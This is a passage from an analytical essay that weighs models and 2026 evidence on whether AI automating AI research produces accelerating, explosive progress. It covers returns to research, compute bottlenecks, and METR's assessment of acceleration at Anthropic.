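Eth and Davidson then make three adjustments. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools, multiply the gains from better training and might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out, might raise it by up to another factor of two. This gives a best guess for *r* of roughly 1 to 4. But hardware was improving during the years they studied, and some of the software progress may have depended on it, so they lower the guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a world where hardware stays fixed.

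The evidence for this range is limited. The two upward adjustments are judgements about what is plausible, and Epoch AI's central estimates are all 1.6 or lower, except for logic programs. The image-recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. The number of people in the field is also a crude measure of effort, because their average ability may have changed as the field grew. Chess programs and image classifiers may be poor guides to the systems that would do AI research.

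Forethought also cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, which seems reasonable because the evidence falls on both sides of the threshold.

*r* must also eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of computers can do. Forethought guesses that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before then, which would be 40 doublings. In that guess, more than half of the doublings come from AI learning more efficiently than the human brain does, and nobody knows how much more efficiently it could learn.

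### Adding chips and money

A software loop that is too weak to cause acceleration alone might cause it with help from other loops. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

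Some illustrative numbers show how little help the software loop may need. Suppose AI does all software research, with *r* = 0.7:

1. Each 1% improvement in software slows further software progress by about 0.43%, since 1/0.7 − 1 = 0.43. If chips also improve by 0.43%, they can run enough extra AI researchers to cancel this.
2. Suppose *r* is 5 for chips, the figure that Eth and Davidson give for the graphics processors used in AI. A 0.43% improvement in chips then slows further chip progress by a fifth of that, or about 0.09%.
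3. Meanwhile the effective number of AI researchers has grown by 1.43%, because of the better software and the better chips. Chip progress can keep up if these extra researchers speed it up by 0.09%.

The third step requires an elasticity of only 0.06. In the simplest models of automation, AI would reach this by doing 6% of the tasks in chip research. Above that level, progress in both software and chips accelerates, even though the software loop would fade on its own. If chips improved only at a constant human pace, software would keep growing exponentially but would not accelerate.

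Money could also supply the missing 0.43%. Spending more on human researchers doesn't by itself restore Kremer's loop, because their wages rise too. But an AI company can spend its extra revenue on chips to run more AI researchers, much as better farming once fed more people.

In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5% of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. However, the simulation assumes the hardest step, the full automation of software research, and the date can't be taken literally because it comes from a formula in which growth becomes infinite. The simulation is more useful for showing that an *r* below 1 for software alone doesn't rule out acceleration.

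Forethought reaches a similar conclusion, with estimates it calls very rough. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI automates both software and chip research, and at about 90% if robots also build the chips. Unless raw materials run short, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so physical production has constant returns even without better designs.

### Work that doesn't speed up

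Automation helps much less if some steps can't speed up. If 90% of a process runs 100 times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole process takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original time, so it runs about 9 times faster. Even if the 90% ran a million times faster, the whole process would run only about 10 times faster. Automating more of the process helps more. If 99% of it runs 100 times faster, the whole process runs about 50 times faster.

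With a fixed bottleneck, better AI soon stops making research faster. The loop gives one large gain and then fades, even if *r* was well above 1 when measured before the bottleneck took hold.

This arithmetic assumes that research needs every step in fixed proportions, but extra work on one task can often partly make up for less work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if inputs must combine in fixed proportions and above 1 if they replace each other easily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61 for research tasks. If AI does 90% of the tasks at unlimited speed and people concentrate on the rest, the paper's formula gives a maximum speed-up of about 370 times, compared with 10 times for fixed proportions.

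His main argument is that the software loop must meet two conditions instead of one. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of computing power, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company must spread the same computers over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. The return to research must exceed 1 for both efficiency and the limit that the remaining human tasks impose.

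Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability return at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate depends on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete and on an assumption about how many long tasks AI research contains. In 49% of his simulations, both returns exceeded 1.

That is almost the same as Forethought's 50%, but the two estimates aren't independent, because they draw on much of the same research into efficiency. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by about a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs combined.

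Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. But computing power can be a bottleneck even when no human tasks remain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company needs computing power to run AI researchers, to test their ideas and to train the resulting models. Tadepalli's model covers only the first use.

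### Can researchers replace experiments?

Suppose a company suddenly has a million AI researchers but no additional computers for experiments. The researchers might choose experiments so carefully that they need far fewer, or most might have to wait for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' past purchases to try to estimate which is more likely.

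They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used more of it per employee. For every 1% that wages rose relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. An elasticity of substitution of 2.6 means that researchers and computing power replace each other easily, so the ordinary test of whether *r* exceeds 1 would apply.

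The second version of their analysis gives the opposite answer. It assumes researchers need experiments close in size to the company's biggest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing power got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean researchers and large experiments combine in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

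If the second version is right, the loop can accelerate only if φ is above 1. But with φ above 1, a constant number of human researchers could already have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Evidence from other industries also points to φ below 1.

The data can't settle the matter. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments that a company can run is its research computing power divided by its training computing power, so this assumption makes that number constant. The second estimate therefore depends on changes in staff numbers and provides no independent evidence about large experiments. The first estimate uses somewhat better data, but it isn't the relevant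 one if experiments need to grow along with the models.

Eth and Davidson think that AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and a large workforce could remove bugs beforehand and stop unpromising runs early. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. These savings are plausible, but they help less if the models worth testing keep getting bigger.

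### Software progress that depended on bigger computers

Small experiments are also less useful if the best ideas only help at large scale. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed modern features from a small model and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the features saved less than half the computing power, and all of them together made training less than 10 times more efficient.

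They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. The Transformer was about 8 times more efficient at reaching an easy target but 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one that took more computing power. Extending this trend to the computing power they take as typical of notable models in 2023 gives the Transformer an advantage of about 350 times. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for an efficiency gain of about 3,400 times. The Transformer and the better balance made up 88% of the doublings in that gain, and both matter more as models grow.

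This weakens any estimate of *r* that treats past efficiency gains purely as a result of research. If computers had stayed as they were in 2012, researchers could still have invented the Transformer but would have gained much less from it. An AI company whose hardware stops growing would be better off, because it would already have very large computers and could get the full benefit of any new design that suits them. But the new design's advantage would not keep growing without further research, the way the Transformer's did as computers grew.

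A company that ran only small experiments to save computing power would also find it harder to discover an innovation as important as the Transformer. An idea with large benefits at full scale may do little for a small model, or even make it worse, so the company may discard it. This is the main weakness in Eth and Davidson's argument that AI researchers could rely on small experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. The same series of models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. A company could therefore report exponential efficiency gains over an old design without having found anything new.

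However, they extrapolated a long way themselves. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, so a small error in the trend would become a large one at the scale used in 2023. They also left out improvements in training data and everything since 2023, including the recent growth of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. The study is a good reason to lower *r* for fixed hardware, as Eth and Davidson had already done, but it doesn't show by how much.

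### Waiting for training runs and factories

Delays also slow these loops. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, bringing new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. The loops that Forethought considers most likely to accelerate progress also have the longest delays.

If each generation of AI takes three months to train and is twice as good as the last, AI improves 16-fold a year, however many researchers work on it. Progress can accelerate only if gains per generation grow or training runs get shorter. Improvements that don't require retraining the whole model, such as fine-tuning or better tools, could add some progress between training runs.

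Eth and Davidson expect companies to shorten their training runs as algorithms improve. In their example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and the company uses this to make runs a third as long and still train a model with the equivalent of ten times the computing power. Measured in doublings, about a third of the improvement goes into saving time. If companies did this in every generation and had no other source of improvement, only two-thirds of the doublings would add to the research workforce, and *r* would have to exceed about 1.5, not 1, for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, though they call the question open.

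*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues more generally that there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of changes and tests, and each round depends on the one before. Standard models leave out this limit by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Training runs also have steps that must happen in order, and a million AI researchers would have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results.

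Trammell treats the ability to use many researchers at once as a technology that can improve. If it improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusions about *r* hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once rather than continually.

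Past data are little help in predicting which of these will happen, since human research teams never grew fast enough to test the limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Such an experiment would have to separate the harm from crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem.

### A large speed-up without acceleration

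Automation could make AI progress much faster even if *r* is below 1. According to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), only a few hundred people do software research at the leading AI companies, and AI could replace them with the equivalent of millions. Estimates of the resulting speed-up range from 2 to 20 times, though Forethought calls them very speculative. The estimated speed-up is far smaller than the increase in the workforce, as one would expect if experiments and duplicated work slow progress.

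The speed-up might not come all at once. Eth and Davidson note that the first AI systems able to do all of the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Until efficiency improved, ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people. AI will also probably take over research tasks gradually. Progress could keep getting faster as it does, even if *r* is below 1, and then slow down once every task is automated.

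For example, suppose software doubles every six months before automation, and automation cuts the next doubling to one month. With *r* = 0.7 and fixed hardware, the doublings after that take about 40, 54, 73 and 98 days, and after 14 months the pace is back to one doubling every six months. By then software is 64 times better than when automation began. At the old pace, it would be about 5 times better.

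Suppose a second company has *r* = 1.2, so its progress accelerates, but it gets no initial speed-up, perhaps because its AI researchers are expensive to run. Its first doubling takes six months and its second a little over five, so after 14 months its software is only about 6 times better. The first company would stay ahead for almost three years, even though its loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. A burst of progress just after automation is therefore poor evidence that *r* exceeds 1. Better evidence would be several further doublings, each quicker than the last, after AI had taken over the research and while computing power stayed the same.

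## What measurements of AI research show so far

During 2026, AI companies published much data about how their own researchers use AI. In September, Cunningham and eight other economists used some of it to estimate whether AI improvements already feed back strongly enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They found that the feedback was probably still too weak, but getting stronger. In November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before. Both findings can be right, because a feedback loop can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

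### A threshold of 15% per point

In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research yields better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first, *r*, is the return to research. The second, ε<sub>R,C</sub>, is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, where "research effort" combines people, AI systems and the computing power for experiments. The third, ε<sub>C,A</sub>, is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

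The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks into one score, which lets Epoch AI compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is from February 2025.

Two of the three numbers have rough estimates. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. The number of researchers and the computing power available to them have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. The third number can be estimated from how index scores rise with training compute, if we assume that better algorithms help in the same way as more computing power. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency then adds about 0.065 points, and a doubling adds about 4.5.

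Nobody has a good estimate of the second number, but for progress to keep its pace without outside help, it would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index must then raise research effort by at least 15%. This is because, with a return of 1, each further point takes about 15% more research effort than the last, and AI would have to supply all of that extra effort. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

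One comparison uses a staff survey from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

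With 9% instead of 15%, the product of the three numbers is about 0.59, so AI supplied about three-fifths of the growth in research effort needed for steady algorithmic progress. More people and more chips had to supply the rest.

### Doubts about both figures

The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ widely. The table shows the recalculated threshold for several of these estimates, with everything else unchanged.

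| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, the threshold is below 9% and the conclusion reverses. But total research effort may have been growing faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. In that case, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. The third number is also uncertain, because it relies on the assumption that algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

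The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their own gain, and point out that people are only one input to research. If research depended equally on people and experiments, making the people four times as productive would only double research effort, or about 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If the first eight points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, the gain per point would have risen from 5% to 13%, with the same average of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such a rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic test in which Claude and human researchers each chose what to do next in AI research projects. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the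 time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine economists, call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The calculation identifies which quantities matter and shows that a fourfold gain need not be enough to reach the threshold, but it can't establish that the loop is below it, because one of the inputs could be off by a factor of two.

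### Narrow and broad acceleration

A single index also combines different kinds of capability, so Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that help to improve algorithms from the broad skills that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow skills. If AI kept getting better at optimising AI, algorithmic progress would accelerate even if AI remained mediocre at running a sales team.

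For broad skills to accelerate too, algorithmic gains would have to keep carrying over to them. They might not if, say, broad skills depend on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and games. This acceleration could still spread to broad skills, because a system that is good only at optimisation might find an algorithm that learns new jobs from very few examples.

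Even a narrow acceleration might be brief if AI helps with only some kinds of algorithm. The low-level programs that run calculations on a chip are easy for AI to improve because engineers can time them. But a program that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI improves the kinds of algorithm it can, then slows when most of the remaining gains are in other kinds.

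The distinction affects how to read nearly all the evidence, since researchers have mostly measured AI on tasks that are easy to check.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote or co-wrote 80% of the company's code as of May 2026, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its programming tool, Claude Code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman gave a similar share for his company in April. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Both figures are self-reported, and they are a poor measure of speed because a model can write most of the code while people spend as long as ever deciding what to write and checking it.

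Anthropic's other measure covers research as a whole. The company published it in September along with other measurements of the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leading", AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

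In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none had reached AL5.

A modest, gradual improvement could have produced the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, because the share counts only tasks that reach that level. The index is also a company's rating of its own work, made with its own product. And the tasks that Claude leads may not be the ones that limit progress, so a 26% share doesn't imply any particular gain in speed.

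### How much more researchers get done

The most rigorous study of AI's effect on productivity is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that AI brought no clear gain at the time, but the tools have changed so much since then that its main result doesn't apply to 2026.

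Its finding about self-reports is more durable. METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had doubled the value of their work in March 2026. Looking back, they estimated a 1.3-fold increase for March 2025, although METR's trial had measured a loss in that period. The survey and the trial covered different people, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the estimates for March 2026 too.

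| Group and date | What AI changed | Size of the change | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, early 2025 | Time taken per task | 19% longer | Randomised trial |
| Technical workers, March 2025 | Value of work | 1.3 times | Self-reported a year later |
| Technical workers, March 2026 | Value of work | 2 times | Self-reported |
| Technical workers, early 2026 | Speed of work | 3 times | Self-reported |
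| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Productivity | About 4 times | Self-reported |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Productivity | About 12 times | Self-reported in informal polls |

The technical workers reported a larger change in speed than in value, as one would expect if AI mostly speeds up the less valuable parts of a job. The newest and largest figure comes from polls on Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that it is twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions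 in its 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

Even if the doubling is accurate, it doesn't clearly put Anthropic above the threshold. If its models were gaining 28 index points a year, twice the usual pace, they would gain about 7 to 9 points in three or four months. Doubling productivity over that many points works out to 8 to 10% per point, much the same as before. The increase would exceed 15% per point only if the models had improved by less than about 4.5 points in that time.

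Counting finished code avoids the problem of self-assessment but has others. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive overall, though he says others at METR disagree.

Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code, and each result needs a fixed amount of code. If AI then writes the code instantly, the researcher can produce twice as many results, using twice as much code. These assumptions cannot explain an eightfold rise in code. Either researchers are using plentiful code in place of other work, in which case they gain more than twofold, or the additional code is worth less than the old. Kwa rules out the second possibility by assuming that code is as good and concise as before.

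That assumption is doubtful. One reader of Kwa's post described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often, since writing the code had never been the hard part. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap outside the AI companies. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If finished work at Anthropic rose with code in the same proportion, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work. Anthropic's researchers may well make better use of extra code than the average developer does, but the comparison shows that an eightfold rise in code can produce a much smaller rise in results.

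### Research that AI does alone

People still direct most AI research, so the productivity figures mainly measure how much AI helps as an assistant. A loop that ran without people would require AI to choose problems, do the work and judge the results.

Tests so far suggest that AI is strongest at the middle step. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of recent system cards, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but fail most complex debugging problems. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports more favourable figures from Anthropic for Claude Code. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Claude Code's success rate on open-ended problems, where neither the solution nor the criterion for success is clear in advance, rose from under 20% to 76%. However, these were coding issues at one company, and Anthropic used a language model to sort them by difficulty.

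In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to real research by giving them the questions behind two papers that had not yet been published. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did similarly on one of the papers. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but the failures are informative because the agents had completed the engineering.

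In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's account, people also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours. Because of this help, a success rate that includes those tasks measures the combined performance of people and AI.

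Anthropic staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that there are some signs it will soon contribute more on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

However, AI doesn't need to be autonomous to cause acceleration. In the three-number condition, an assistant that makes every researcher 15% more productive per index point counts as much as an AI system that does the extra work alone. Whether the AI is autonomous will matter later, because the supply of people to assist and supervise grows slowly.

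### Whether AI is improving faster

The most direct evidence is the pace of AI progress, although a faster pace can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that method, so the acceleration doesn't show that AI was speeding up research.

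Progress at the public frontier has since looked steady. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the highest score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 points a year Epoch found in data up to the end of 2025. Taken alone, this evidence suggests that AI progress sped up in 2024 and then held its new pace.

Scores for Anthropic's internal models are evidence against this. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October for their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in Zvi's *AI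 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was less certain than the interval implies, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Those models also explain much of the difference between METR's figure and the public trend, so the evidence for acceleration depends partly on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test.

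The estimate also varies with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their actual ability, which would make the recent rise look too steep and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 may be a fair estimate for Anthropic.

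METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. So the figure is good evidence that narrow skills improved faster at one company, but rather weak evidence about broad skills.

### Whether AI is the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains the argument that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the faster progress but can't explain why it has lasted.

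Readers mostly have to take METR's word for this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check.

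Anthropic's incentives to report acceleration are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose research is speeding up. But it had also promised to have stronger security in place by the time AI allowed it to make two years of progress in one, which is a reason not to announce that point too early. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

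Outsiders had been more cautious than either. Zvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. A doubling is more persuasive when the people who find it had expected little. The 80% share, though, is still a judgement about evidence that almost nobody outside Anthropic can see.

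### What doubling the pace requires

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so algorithms must account for all the additional progress. Cotra estimates that they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and allows for 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.
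2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important and the computing power for experiments hasn't grown faster, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary gain in labour is perhaps 10 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR gave the polls almost no weight and the second step depends on an assumed balance between labour and experiments. If labour mattered more than experiments, a much smaller gain would be enough.

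One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. A doubling caused by AI would also be evidence against that estimate, unless AI found ways to get more out of each experiment.

### A higher pace or a rising one

Cotra's essay argues that if the speed-up compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Many people at AI companies also think the loop has started. OpenAI wrote that it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, and an executive at Google has said much the same. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. These people have better information than outsiders, but their careers and shares depend on whether they are right.

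Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI is improving AI but expects no such explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects earlier in 2026, he argues that friction will reduce the gain more and more. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful to people. The best researchers make many improvements work together, which is much harder to score. Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four, a few researchers can keep 30 or 40 busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Finally, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

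Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that the evidence shows productivity rising to a higher level but not compounding. He also finds that OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat.

The doubling at Anthropic doesn't refute Lambert, who expected a big step in 2026. It is also consistent with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which a loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still multiply the pace of progress while people and chips keep increasing as before. With a strength of 0.59, each unit of progress leads to another 0.59 units, which lead to 0.35 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 units. A loop with a strength of only 0.5 would eventually double the pace and then leave it there.

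| Strength of the loop | Effect on the pace of progress if outside inputs grow as before |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Settles at 1.4 times the old pace |
| 0.5 | Settles at 2 times |
| 0.59 | Settles at 2.4 times |
| 0.8 | Settles at 5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

A loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through a doubling, so a single measurement of twice the old pace fits either view. METR's comparison covers only two periods, before and after October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace is still increasing. Lambert's position is less secure than it sounds, because the table shows that small gains in strength matter more as the loop gets stronger. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the final pace from 2 times the old pace to 5 times. For his position to hold, his frictions would have to keep the strength down while the models get better at research.

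METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within twelve months. But it said it was not confident, and it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed this part of the analysis from the public version, although it is the part most relevant to Lambert's argument.

More data from other companies would help. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. This measure has the advantage of not depending on which tasks a benchmark includes, but a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily a better researcher.

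Deliberate delays may also make the next year of data from Anthropic hard to interpret. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has moved the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except for safety research, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Waiting periods lengthen each cycle in which one model helps build the next, so slower progress in 2027 would not by itself mean that the feedback had weakened.
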